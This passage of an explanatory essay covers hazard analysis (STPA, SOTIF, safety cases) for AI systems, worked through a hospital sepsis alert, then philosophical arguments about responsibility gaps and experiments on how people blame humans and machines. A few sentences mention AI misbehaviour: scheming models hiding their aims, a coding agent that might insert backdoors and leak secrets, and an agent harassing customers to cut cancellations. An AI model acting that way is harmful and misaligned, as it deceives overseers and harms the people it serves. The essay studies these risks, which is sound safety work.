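4. Work out loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might take an unsafe action or why a safe one might not have its intended effect.

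A control action can be unsafe in four ways. A hospital's use of antibiotics illustrates all of them:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | A doctor does not prescribe antibiotics to a patient with sepsis |
| Harmful when given | A doctor prescribes a drug to which the patient is allergic |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | A nurse gives the first dose before taking blood for a culture, so the laboratory may not find the bacteria |
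| Stopped too soon or continued too long | A doctor ends the course while the infection persists |

Barrett and colleagues expect people who supervise AI to find timing and duration especially difficult, because the AI may act much faster than they can.

In the fourth step, the analyst looks for causes of the unsafe action. For human operators, *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) suggests checking for late or unclear feedback, a mistaken understanding of how the system behaves, and errors in written procedures. The analyst then writes requirements to prevent the scenario or limit its effects.

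### A sepsis alert worked through

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to a Dutch system, still in development, that predicts sepsis in premature babies. The simplified example here concerns adults and has three controllers: the software's developer, the hospital and a doctor.

The main loss is death or injury from late treatment. Patients could also suffer harm from treatment they did not need, and staff could lose time that other patients needed. Three hazards follow:

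- A patient with sepsis is waiting without anyone having assessed them.
- A patient without sepsis is receiving treatment for it.
- Alerts are taking up so much of the doctors' time that they cannot attend to other patients.

The developer is at the top of the control diagram. It supplies the model, a recommended threshold and updates, and should receive performance data. The hospital, at the next level, sets the threshold, decides who receives alerts and how quickly they must respond, and should receive data on missed cases as well as on alerts. The doctor examines patients and orders tests and drugs, using the patients' symptoms, lab results and the alerts as feedback.

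The software's position in the diagram depends on the hospital's rules, and Rismani and colleagues drew two versions for the Dutch system. If doctors may ignore the alarm, it is only feedback to them. If the hospital requires them to follow it, the software is a controller placed above them, even if the hospital still calls it a decision aid.

Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, provide figures for a loss scenario in a real alert system. They tested a model from Epic, a US supplier of medical records software, on data from 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, and missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. Only 183 of the flagged stays, about one in 38, involved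 a patient with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

Frequent false alarms could lead to a loss. Suppose a doctor has seen about seven false alarms for every true one. On a busy night, an alert arrives for a patient who has no fever. The doctor finishes other work first, and the patient gets antibiotics four hours late. The software applied its threshold correctly, and the doctor made a reasonable guess from experience. The hospital's managers notice nothing wrong because they track only whether alerts go out on time.

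Each controller took an unsafe action, and each action leads to a requirement:

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Recommends a threshold tuned on other hospitals' patients | Publish the share of cases caught and the number of false alarms at each threshold, using only scores from before treatment began |
| Hospital | Does not change the threshold when doctors start ignoring alerts | Test the model silently on its own patients first, cap the alerts per shift, and review missed cases every month |
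| Doctor | Examines a flagged patient too late | Examine the patient within 30 minutes or hand over to a named colleague |

The requirement placed on the doctor is fair only if the hospital meets its own requirement. A doctor who received 20 alerts in a shift and took 15 minutes for each examination would spend five hours on alerts.

Epic's model performed worse at this hospital than the company had reported. Wong and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.63, compared with Epic's figures of 0.76 to 0.83. But meeting those figures would not have removed the hazard. If the AUC had been 0.80 and the model had still flagged 17% of the patients without sepsis, it would have caught about 59% of cases instead of 33%, assuming the scores followed bell curves, and about four in five alerts would still have been false.

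These figures describe the model before Epic revised it in 2022. STAT, a health news outlet, reported that the company changed its definition of when sepsis begins and recommended training the model on each hospital's own data. Epic also reduced the model's reliance on doctors' orders for antibiotics, which are a poor early warning because a doctor who orders them often already suspects an infection. Rismani and colleagues listed the same kind of problem as a hazard for the Dutch system, but they did so after the criticism of Epic's model, so it does not count as a prediction.

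### SOTIF and unknown situations

Carmakers have a standard for hazards that arise without a fault. It is ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which appeared in full in 2022. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in a vehicle's electronics. SOTIF relies on three concepts, which the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe illustrates:

- A functional insufficiency is a weakness in the specification or in the system's performance, such as the lack of any provision for jaywalkers in Uber's software.
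- A triggering condition is a situation that turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour, such as Elaine Herzberg pushing her bicycle across the road.
- Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the maker did not intend but could expect. An operator who stops watching the road is an example.

The standard divides driving situations into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The engineers know about the situation and the car handles it | The engineers know that the car handles it badly |
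| Unknown | Nobody has considered the situation, but the car would handle it | Nobody has considered it, and the car would handle it badly |

Engineers deal with known hazards by redesigning the car or restricting its use, and they search for unknown hazards through analysis, simulation and road tests. Separating the two helps them decide which work to do. Uber, for example, already knew about jaywalkers, so it needed to redesign its car or restrict its use more than it needed further test driving.

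Engineers can estimate the chance that a system will meet a type of situation that never came up in testing. Suppose a company makes 10,000 test drives, notes one unusual situation from each, and finds 40 types that occurred exactly once. By the Good-Turing method, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, the chance that the next drive brings a new type is about 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%. The estimate is reliable only if later drives resemble the test drives, and it doesn't show how many of the new situations would be dangerous.

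### Limits on where a system may operate

A developer can also avoid a hazard by keeping the system away from it. A vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions it was designed for, which might include certain streets, speeds and kinds of weather.

A limit on the conditions in which a system may operate is only useful if someone notices when the system has crossed it. A car can compare its position with a map, but a sepsis model won't necessarily detect that the hospital has switched to a different blood test. The system also needs a safe way to respond when it reaches the limit. Cruise's self-driving cars were meant to respond safely to a minor collision by pulling over, but one dragged a woman along the road while doing so.

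General-purpose models are harder to confine because people use them for so many things. Several practitioners whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed doubted that hazard analysis would work for a system with no defined use. In later work on an image generator, Rismani and colleagues dealt with this by analysing one use, in which an artist makes and publishes a storyboard. This is practical, but a company whose customers use its model in many different ways can analyse only a few of those uses.

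*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes a limit based on the model's abilities instead of its location. If those abilities outgrow the safeguards, the operator must strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what the current ones can cover. The difficulty is measuring the model's abilities soon enough to do this.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the *Piper Alpha* fire killed 167 people in 1988.

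For the sepsis alert, the main claim might be that the software is safe enough for the hospital's adult wards. One supporting claim would be that doctors examine flagged patients within 30 minutes, with response times as evidence. Another would be that staff find the patients the model misses, with the monthly reviews as evidence. A critic can then challenge a specific claim. For instance, the model missed two-thirds of the cases in Wong and colleagues' data, so the claim about missed patients would need very strong evidence.

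In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) argues that without a systematic search for hazards, nobody can be highly confident that a safety case covers every significant risk. He also cites a prediction by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that justify such confidence, partly because it is hard to rule out scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. Mylius thinks STPA would still improve the risk assessments that companies make without a full safety case.

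A safety case can also go out of date. If the developer retrains the sepsis model, last year's response times may no longer support the argument, because doctors may react differently to the new alerts. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) draws on experience with other critical systems to examine how AI companies' safety frameworks should change as their models become more capable.

### What trials of the methods have found

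In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA. The participants agreed that both methods would bring useful structure to their work, which they often did case by case. They liked that STPA starts from harm to people, and noticed that FMEA pays little attention to how people use a system.

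Participants were less sure that their employers would adopt either method. One product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Participants also wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before exploring it. None of them had expertise in safety engineering, and they had only ten minutes to discuss each method. The interviews are therefore better evidence about obstacles to adoption than about how many hazards the methods find.

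A year later, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, used both methods on the same product, an image generator for artists. They counted failure modes for FMEA and unsafe control actions for STPA at three stages:

| Stage | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with safety filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by an artist | 11 | 9 |
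| Total | 47 | 47 |

The tie doesn't mean the methods are equally good. The same lead author carried out all six analyses, and the lists were not exhaustive, so the totals partly reflect when she stopped adding entries. An entry on one list also isn't equivalent to an entry on the other.

Using both FMEA and STPA, the researchers found that a filter for non-English text could remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. This suggests that FMEA can find more than broken parts, since an analyst can treat unintended behaviour as a failure. But only STPA revealed problems between teams. For example, the responsible AI team might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them, or the product team might never see the results from the filter that checks finished images.

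In 2024, Rismani and colleagues tested STPA on the Dutch sepsis system, an insulin pump controlled by a learning algorithm, and an image generator. They found 12 unsafe control actions in the part of the sepsis analysis that concerned doctors and 17 in the algorithm's operation inside the pump. They concluded that STPA's steps suit AI but need some changes, such as looking for scenarios in which retraining or wider use takes a system beyond its existing safeguards. They checked their results against the literature and with experts. These checks can confirm that a hazard is plausible but not that the list of hazards is complete.

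Most other evidence comes from demonstrations of the method. Barrett and colleagues tried their own version on an imaginary AI agent that searches chats for bomb threats on behalf of an intelligence agency. They found this version straightforward to use but did not compare it with any other method. They cite Ayvali's essay *Beyond Alignment* (2025) as a demonstration of STPA during AI development. They also cite Mylius's analysis of an AI coding agent that might insert backdoors and leak secrets, in which STPA helped identify causes that a less structured search could miss.

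Leveson and Thomas make the most favourable claim, that in comparisons on conventional systems, STPA found everything the older methods found and more. In some of these comparisons, the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only those using STPA found its cause. That is a much better test than counting entries, because the right answer is known. But Leveson and Thomas created the method, and nobody seems to have published a similar test on AI systems. A good one would give several teams the same design without telling them about a known accident, and record the hazards they found, the false warnings they raised and the hours they spent.

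### Criticisms of hazard analysis

A small study takes a modest amount of time. In the image generator trial, each analysis covered one stage and took 10 to 12 hours, so all six took 60 to 72 hours. That excludes eight interviews and three workshops held to find out how the product worked. An analysis of a whole product would take much longer. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using language models for the repetitive parts, which should save time. However, a model could also fill a list with familiar hazards and give a tired reviewer less reason to look for others.

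Results also depend on the analyst, who chooses the losses and sets the system's boundary. An analyst who leaves night staffing outside the boundary of the sepsis system will not find hazards that arise from night staffing. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a formal procedure for beginners who get stuck, which also helps reviewers find gaps. Rismani and colleagues recommend using several analysts with different backgrounds and comparing their lists.

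Comparing lists also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards everyone has missed. Suppose two analysts work separately and find 40 and 30 hazards, with 20 on both lists. The second analyst found half of the first one's hazards. If she also found half of all hazards, there are 60 in total. The two lists together contain 50 of them, which leaves ten missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

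Another objection is that STPA gives no probabilities. *RL-STPA* (2026) describes it as a worst-case method, which suits the search for hazards but doesn't help much in choosing between remedies. Suppose the hospital with Epic's old model could pay for extra checks on either flagged or unflagged patients. The unflagged group contained about twice as many sepsis cases (1,709 compared with 843), but staff would have to check about 18 unflagged patients to find each case, compared with about eight flagged ones. STPA can identify both groups as at risk, but the hospital needs measurements to decide where to spend its money. FMEA does produce a number, but it does so by multiplying three guesses, so it can't replace those measurements.

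Hazard analysis also cannot settle whether a product should exist. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. An analyst might make it slightly safer, but that would not answer people who object to automating the judgement at all.

The most serious worry is false assurance. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that no method can guarantee a complete list of hazards, but a long, tidy document can make managers think they have one. A company may also value the document mainly as proof of reasonable care if someone sues. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who wrote it had missed serious dangers, partly because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown successfully for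 30 years must be safe.

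## Philosophical arguments about who is to blame

Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame for a harm only if they meet two conditions. The control condition is that they helped cause the harm through a free choice and could have acted otherwise. The knowledge condition is that they knew, or should have known, what might follow. A company that has searched its product for hazards has a better idea of the harm the product might cause, so ignorance becomes a weaker excuse.

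Both conditions have a stricter and a looser version. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts a model based on culpability, which requires a voluntary choice and actual knowledge of the facts, with one based on negligence. The negligence model requires only that the person caused the damage and could reasonably have foreseen it. A hospital manager who never asked how many false alarms the sepsis software raised has an excuse under the culpability model but probably not under the negligence model. (Psychologists find that choice affects how people see their own part: in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice saw a weaker link between their actions and a drone crash.)

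### The original argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody meets these conditions for some of the things that learning machines do. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. Put together, their reasoning runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over it and enough knowledge of the facts.
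2. Some machines learn from experience and act in ways that their makers can neither predict nor control.
3. The makers are therefore not responsible for everything these machines do. Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left home.
4. The people who put the machines to use cannot predict or control them either, so they are not responsible for everything the machines do.
5. The machine cannot be responsible. Sparrow argues that responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and that only something capable of suffering can undergo punishment.
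6. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of the harm.

Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to save battery power by galloping, and then runs into a child. Nobody programmed it to gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect that it would.

Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines, so it must change its moral practices and laws. Sparrow thinks it would be wrong to use autonomous weapons at all, because a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but cannot be held fully responsible for them.

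The second premise is the easiest to challenge. The machines Matthias describes keep learning after they are sold, whereas the developers of many AI products train a model, test it and release a fixed version. These developers still cannot predict every output, but before anyone relies on the model, they can measure how often it goes wrong.

### What changes when the system worked as designed

Matthias starts from a traditional rule that the operator is responsible when a machine runs according to its specification, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. If you burn down your house with an ordinary candle, you are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The rule works for candles because everyone knows what a candle does and can decide where to put it. It works badly for the sepsis software because the doctors who receive the alerts did not choose the threshold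 and may not know what it is.

One of Matthias's examples fits his argument poorly. He describes software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its makers deliberately tuned it to miss very few cancers, which meant accepting more false alarms. He concludes that the programmer is not responsible for a false alarm. That may be right, but the makers chose which kind of mistake the software would make more often, so if nobody is to blame, it is because they chose well, not because they lacked control.

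People can be responsible for harm to someone they could not have identified in advance. Matthias might reply that the makers knew only a rate. He says that a statistic such as "97% of elevators" running close to their best performance does not establish who is responsible for a particular failure. But a factory owner who releases a poison that will kill about five people in a town of 100,000 cannot plead that he did not know which five. Likewise, makers who know a diagnostic tool's error rate cannot plead that they did not know which patients it would misdiagnose.

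When a system works as designed, the argument is often about whether the risk was justified. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025) gives the example of a drone that makes an emergency landing to avoid a passenger aircraft. Suppose it lands on a greenhouse. The drone did what its makers wanted and the choice was clearly right, so the greenhouse's owner has a claim to a replacement but little reason to be indignant. Uber's one-second braking delay is harder to defend, because the company could have kept a second crew member in the car.

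Blame also depends on who knew about the risk. Sparrow argues that if manufacturers tell buyers that a weapon may attack the wrong target, responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle. That is reasonable when the buyer understands the warning and can act on it. But a warning to the hospital does not help the patients, who bear the risk and never see the contract.

### Foreseen harm and intended harm

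The health service in the screening example foresees that the tool will miss about 500 ill people, but it does not intend to leave them untreated. One test of whether a harm is intended is whether the plan would still work without it. If all 500 learned of their illness some other way, the screening programme would be even more successful.

Suppose an insurer buys software that wrongly rejects 10,000 claims a year, and expects to save money because 6,000 of the claimants will not appeal. The plan would fail if everyone appealed, so the insurer needs the harm to make its savings. According to the doctrine of double effect, a traditional principle in ethics, people may sometimes cause harm as a side effect of doing enough good, but causing the same harm as a means to an end is much harder to justify.

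Some philosophers reject the doctrine because the victims are equally badly off in both cases. Its defenders reply that using people is especially wrong. Further argument seems unlikely to settle this, because each side relies on a judgement that the other does not share.

A harm that starts as a side effect can become a means. The AI agent that reduced cancellations by harassing customers achieved a result the company's managers wanted, but by a method they had not considered. If they find out why cancellations fell and leave the agent running, they are relying on the harassment.

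### Tracing blame to an earlier decision

A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is still to blame because he chose to drink and then drive. Many philosophers apply the same reasoning to AI. Porter and colleagues describe a view on which gaps in responsibility could arise only in a minority of cases, when a system behaves in ways that nobody foresaw. Even then, the people who chose to take the risk of deploying it are responsible. They deserve blame if they showed the people at risk less regard than those people could reasonably expect.

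To be responsible for the harm, the makers of the robot dog must have been able to foresee that kind of harm well enough to take a precaution against it. This is a sensible standard because requiring them to have predicted that the dog would gallop into a child would excuse them, while requiring only that they predicted something could go wrong would also blame everyone who has sold a car. By that standard, they are responsible, because they let the dog change how it moves in homes with children and could have limited its speed.

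There will still be some harms that no one could have foreseen with reasonable effort, but that excuse stops working once the risk is publicly known. A shopkeeper who bought self-learning pricing software in 2010 had a good excuse, because the experiments on collusion by such software had not yet been published.

Johannes Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, denies that there is a responsibility gap even for weapons. As Porter and colleagues summarise it, he argues that military commanders have enough control to be responsible for what their weapons do. Commanders do not choose each shot that human soldiers fire either. Sparrow can reply that an adult soldier who commits a war crime is responsible for it, so the commander answers only for the orders and supervision, whereas with a machine the commander would have to answer for everything. Sparrow already accepts that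 an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible for stray shells. He objects that a weapon that really chooses its own targets is different from a shell, but he admits that he cannot say exactly what such a choice consists of. Without an account of that choice, the comparison with artillery seems closer than the one with children.

### Mapping one harm

The debate often confuses the different meanings of "responsible". Porter and colleagues distinguish them when they analyse the collision of the crewless ship with salt on its sensors. The remote operator saw the danger but lost the connection before they could change course, so they are not answerable for failing to steer, though they might be for failing to raise the alarm. The ship's owner could have kept the cameras free of salt and could have foreseen what would happen otherwise.

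The same scheme applies to harm that occurs without any malfunction. In the sepsis scenario, a doctor had learned from false alarms to distrust the alerts, and a patient got antibiotics late.

| Party | Part in causing the delay | Task or duty | Answerable? | Deserves blame if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Its false alarms taught the doctor to doubt it | A task (scoring patients) but no duties | No | Never, on this account |
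| Developer | Recommended the threshold | Tell hospitals how many false alarms to expect | Yes, if it could foresee that doctors would stop responding | It hid the figures or never measured them |
| Hospital | Set the threshold and the staffing | Make sure that doctors have time to respond | Yes | It knew that doctors were ignoring alerts and changed nothing |
| Doctor | Examined the patient late | Examine flagged patients promptly, if the workload allows | Yes, for the order in which they did their work | A careful colleague would have gone at once |

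Everyone except the software could also be legally liable. The doctor is the easiest person to blame, since their part came last and is recorded in the patient's notes. But they had the least control over the false alarms. The table shows which facts would matter in deciding whether the hospital deserves more blame than the developer, such as what the hospital knew about ignored alerts and when, but it is not enough to settle the question.

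### The problem of many hands

Dennis Thompson (1980) introduced the phrase "many hands" in an article on government. He argued that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result of a policy because so many officials contribute to it. Helen Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, applied the idea to software, which large teams build out of parts that other teams wrote. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) draws on her work to warn that responsibility for AI agents may become so diffuse that it has little effect.

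A vote can produce this problem even among three people. Suppose a hospital committee will switch on the sepsis software if it is accurate enough and doctors have time to respond:

| Member | Accurate enough? | Do doctors have time? | Switch it on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on each condition separately, both pass and the software goes live, although two of the three members think it should not. If patients come to harm, Ben can say he warned about the doctors' time and Cleo can say she warned about accuracy. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a proof by the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees that, for group decisions of this type, the only procedure that avoids both responsibility gaps and fragmentation is to let a single person decide. By fragmentation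 they mean that different people are responsible for different aspects of the outcome.

This is an argument for naming one person who must sign off on a release, although one person is more likely to miss something than three. The proof does not excuse Ben and Cleo, because both could have pointed out after the vote that most of the committee opposed the result.

More than one party can be fully to blame for the same harm. If two people push a car off a cliff, and either could have done it alone, each is fully to blame. Similarly, a developer does not become less blameworthy just because the hospital was careless too. Courts and economists still need to assign shares of compensation, which must add up to a total.

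Custers and colleagues accept that no single party has complete control over a complex technology, but point out that many parties have some control. They would base responsibility on fault, the ability to prevent harm, or benefit from the technology, and they allow for partial duties. For example, a nurse who notices doctors ignoring alerts may have a duty to report it but not to fix it.

*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap is really either the problem of many hands or a question about whether groups can be responsible as groups. This is convincing for systems that work as designed, because people chose the objective, the threshold and where to use the system. An article on AIhub adds that AI systems can act faster than people can intervene. That excuses the person supervising the system, but not the company that chose to run it too fast for anyone to supervise.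 Even Matthias now emphasizes power more than the nature of learning machines. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

### Responsibility without fault

Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Most people would think badly of the driver if he shrugged and said it had nothing to do with him. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, concludes that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they took every reasonable care. A careful driver does not deserve blame, but he owes the parents an account of what happened and an acknowledgement of his part in it.

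Kiener applies this to an accident with a self-driving vehicle. Software engineers, testers, compliance officers, users and the designers of the controls all had a part in it, so he thinks the real problem is an abundance of responsible people. On this view, the developer and the health service owe an answer to each of the 500 patients whom the screening tool misses, even if no better tool existed. In practice, however, a patient who is entitled to an answer from 300 people may not get one from any of them.

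Trystan Goetze argues in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, that developers and deployers have a relationship of "moral entanglement" with their systems because of their professional roles. Parents have a similar relationship with their child. If the child breaks a neighbour's window, they apologise and put things right, even if they could not have prevented it. Goetze says developers and deployers should likewise explain their system's decisions, apologise for its mistakes and fix them, and replace the system if nobody can explain what it does.

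These proposals suit cases where a system causes harm without malfunctioning, because they do not require anyone to find a culprit first. But a company can take responsibility by apologising and then keep running the same system, so an apology is worth little unless the company also pays or changes something. Philosophers also disagree about whether the lorry driver is answerable. David Shoemaker says he is not, because the accident does not reflect his judgement. Kiener admits that his argument is not conclusive. He offers it as the best explanation of how people react to such cases, so someone who reacts differently has little reason to accept it.

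Other harms come from arrangements in which most people behave acceptably. Iris Marion Young's *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006) uses the example of clothes made in sweatshops. Shoppers, retailers and factory owners all take part in a system that harms workers, though many of them break no rule. Young argued that everyone who contributes to such a system shares a responsibility to work with others to change it. In her view, how much each person should do depends on their power, privileges, interest in change and ability to act with others. She meant this forward-looking responsibility to supplement blame for people who do wrong.

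The healthcare algorithm that predicted costs involves both kinds of responsibility. Its developers can be held responsible for choosing costs as the target. They did not create the barriers that made Black patients' care cost less, and replacing the target leaves those barriers in place. On Young's view, hospitals, insurers and governments share responsibility for removing them. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) that people who have a responsibility to change something and do not do so eventually deserve blame. This is a good objection, especially when applied to an insurer that has known about the problem for years.

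### Whether AI systems can share responsibility

Hyungrae Noh (2025), in *Topoi*, proposes sharing responsibility among programmers, users and the AI systems themselves. He does not credit these systems with intentions or moral understanding, according to BetaNews' *Researchers say traditional blame models don't work when AI causes harm*. He argues that people and AI agents should have a shared duty to deal with harm, even if nobody intended or expected it, because this would help to correct errors quickly. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard had already denied that the gap exists. Porter and colleagues summarise his view as being that machines can be responsible in a weaker sense and that people can "sanction" them through control and training.

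Retraining a system achieves only one aim of blame, which is to change future behaviour. Sparrow would say that it is not punishment, because nothing suffers. He adds that if a machine could suffer in a way that made punishment meaningful, people would also owe it moral concern, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier.

Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems cannot deserve blame because they cannot choose to act otherwise. They recognise that the same standard should apply to companies, which have no minds of their own either, and they treat a company's responsibility as ultimately that of its members. A critic could ask whether people can choose otherwise in a sense that no machine could. Matthias and Sparrow both set aside this old problem of free will. A capable AI agent can notice a mistake, report it and correct it. For now, the disagreement between Noh and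 Porter and colleagues is partly about whether to call this a duty, as Noh would, or a task, as Porter and colleagues would.

The practical objection to sharing responsibility with machines is that it shelters people from blame. Porter and colleagues warn that companies could talk of an AI system's responsibility in order to reduce their own. Blaming the system does not necessarily reduce the company's responsibility, since an employer remains responsible for training and supervising staff who are themselves to blame for a mistake. But an employee can lose wages or go to prison, while an AI system has nothing to lose that would compensate a victim, so nobody pays the system's share of the compensation. The case for treating AI systems as responsible parties is stronger when nobody else is left to hold responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* gives the example of an agent that goes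 on operating after its owner has died.

### Whether a gap would matter

It depends what is missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps, which the Dutch childcare benefits scandal can illustrate:

- A culpability gap exists when nobody deserves blame. This is the gap that Matthias described, and it fits the Dutch case worst, because officials chose citizenship as an input.
- A moral accountability gap exists when the people involved cannot explain what they did. The Dutch officials could not say why an application had scored highly.
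- A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get an explanation from the state. Parents could not find out why the tax authority had selected them.
- An active responsibility gap exists when the people who build or use a system are not aware of their duties, or lack the ability or motivation to meet them.

Even when many people are to blame, there may be nobody who can explain a decision to the person it harmed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose keeping systems under meaningful human control. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes two conditions for this. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons, and tracing requires someone to understand the system and accept responsibility for it. The Dutch model would have failed the tracking condition even if a senior official had met the tracing condition, because citizenship was a bad reason to suspect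 someone.

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, John Danaher (2022) argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Suppose two patients need the only free ventilator. Whichever one a doctor chooses, the other may die, and the doctor may feel guilty for years despite doing nothing wrong. Handing the decision to a machine could spare the doctor this guilt. That is humane, but if the machine works as designed, somebody has already decided how it should weigh age against the chance of survival. The hard choice has moved from the doctor to a committee, which has time to think and can publish its reasons. This seems a better argument for letting committees make such choices in advance than for having nobody responsible.

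Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts that anyone has clearly shown when these gaps occur, or that they would be a serious problem. Governments can make companies pay without proving fault, which responds to the worry that people will take less care if nobody can blame them. Matthias himself notes that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. *Responsibility assignment won't solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence* (2022) goes further and expresses doubt that "responsibility" is a good tool for analysing these moral problems.

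Sparrow thinks that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. His objection is not about incentives or money. Königs does not accept it as a reason to worry about responsibility gaps. If human drivers would kill 40 people in a city in a year, each through carelessness, and self-driving cars would kill ten, with nobody at fault, few people would accept 30 more deaths in order to have someone to blame. That choice shows only that having someone to blame matters less than 30 lives, so it could still matter. If both options killed ten, some people would still think it worse for the families if nobody had to answer for the deaths, and others would see no difference.

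## Experiments on whom people blame

Jurors, voters and managers act on their own judgements about who is to blame for a harm, regardless of what philosophers conclude. Researchers have tested how people assign blame when a machine does part of the work.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its name from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. An operator who takes the blame for an automated system similarly protects the technology's reputation.

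Elish developed the idea from two accidents. In one, at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the gauge they used instead was misleading. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a headline.

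The other accident was the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot stopped working, and a pilot pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. Two of the three pilots had mostly flown aircraft in which they monitored a computer. The controls also did not let the two pilots using them feel what the other was doing. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion. A typical report did not mention until its second half that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

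Elish writes that both systems "performed as designed". That is true of much of the automation, but a relief valve at Three Mile Island jammed open and the aircraft's sensors froze. In both cases, the design left people badly placed to deal with a small failure.

The idea implies that people will blame the nearest operator, even one with little control, especially just after a highly publicised accident. Elish thinks this is less likely when the facts emerge slowly, as they did with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press reported the accidents nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the *New York Times* blamed the computer in a headline.

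Elish chose these cases to illustrate a concept, so they can't show how common the pattern is. Experimenters can test part of the pattern by keeping the harm the same and changing who was in control.

### Crashes with two drivers

Awad and Levine (2020) asked people about cars with a main driver and a second driver whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes. Each driver could be a human or a machine. In the most important scenario, the main driver heads for a pedestrian, the second driver does nothing, and the pedestrian dies.

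Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, an earlier version of the paper, give the combined averages for 786 Americans:

| Main driver | Second driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of second driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
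| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

Participants blamed humans roughly the same amount whether they shared control of the car with a machine or another person. They rated machines 11 to 15 points lower on blame when the machines shared control with a human. This fits only half of Elish's idea, because participants blamed the machine less but didn't blame the human much more.

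When the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into a pedestrian, participants gave the second driver more than 80 points, whether it was a human or a machine. This suggests they were not lenient toward machines in general.

The gap in blame between humans and machines also shrank in later studies. It was about 17 points in the first two studies, which used paid online workers, 11 points when the researchers presented the crash as a newspaper article, and 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans (95% interval about 0.9 to 4.3). Awad and Levine warn that juries may put too little pressure on carmakers. The representative sample is the best guide to what jurors think, and it supports a much milder warning than the early studies do.

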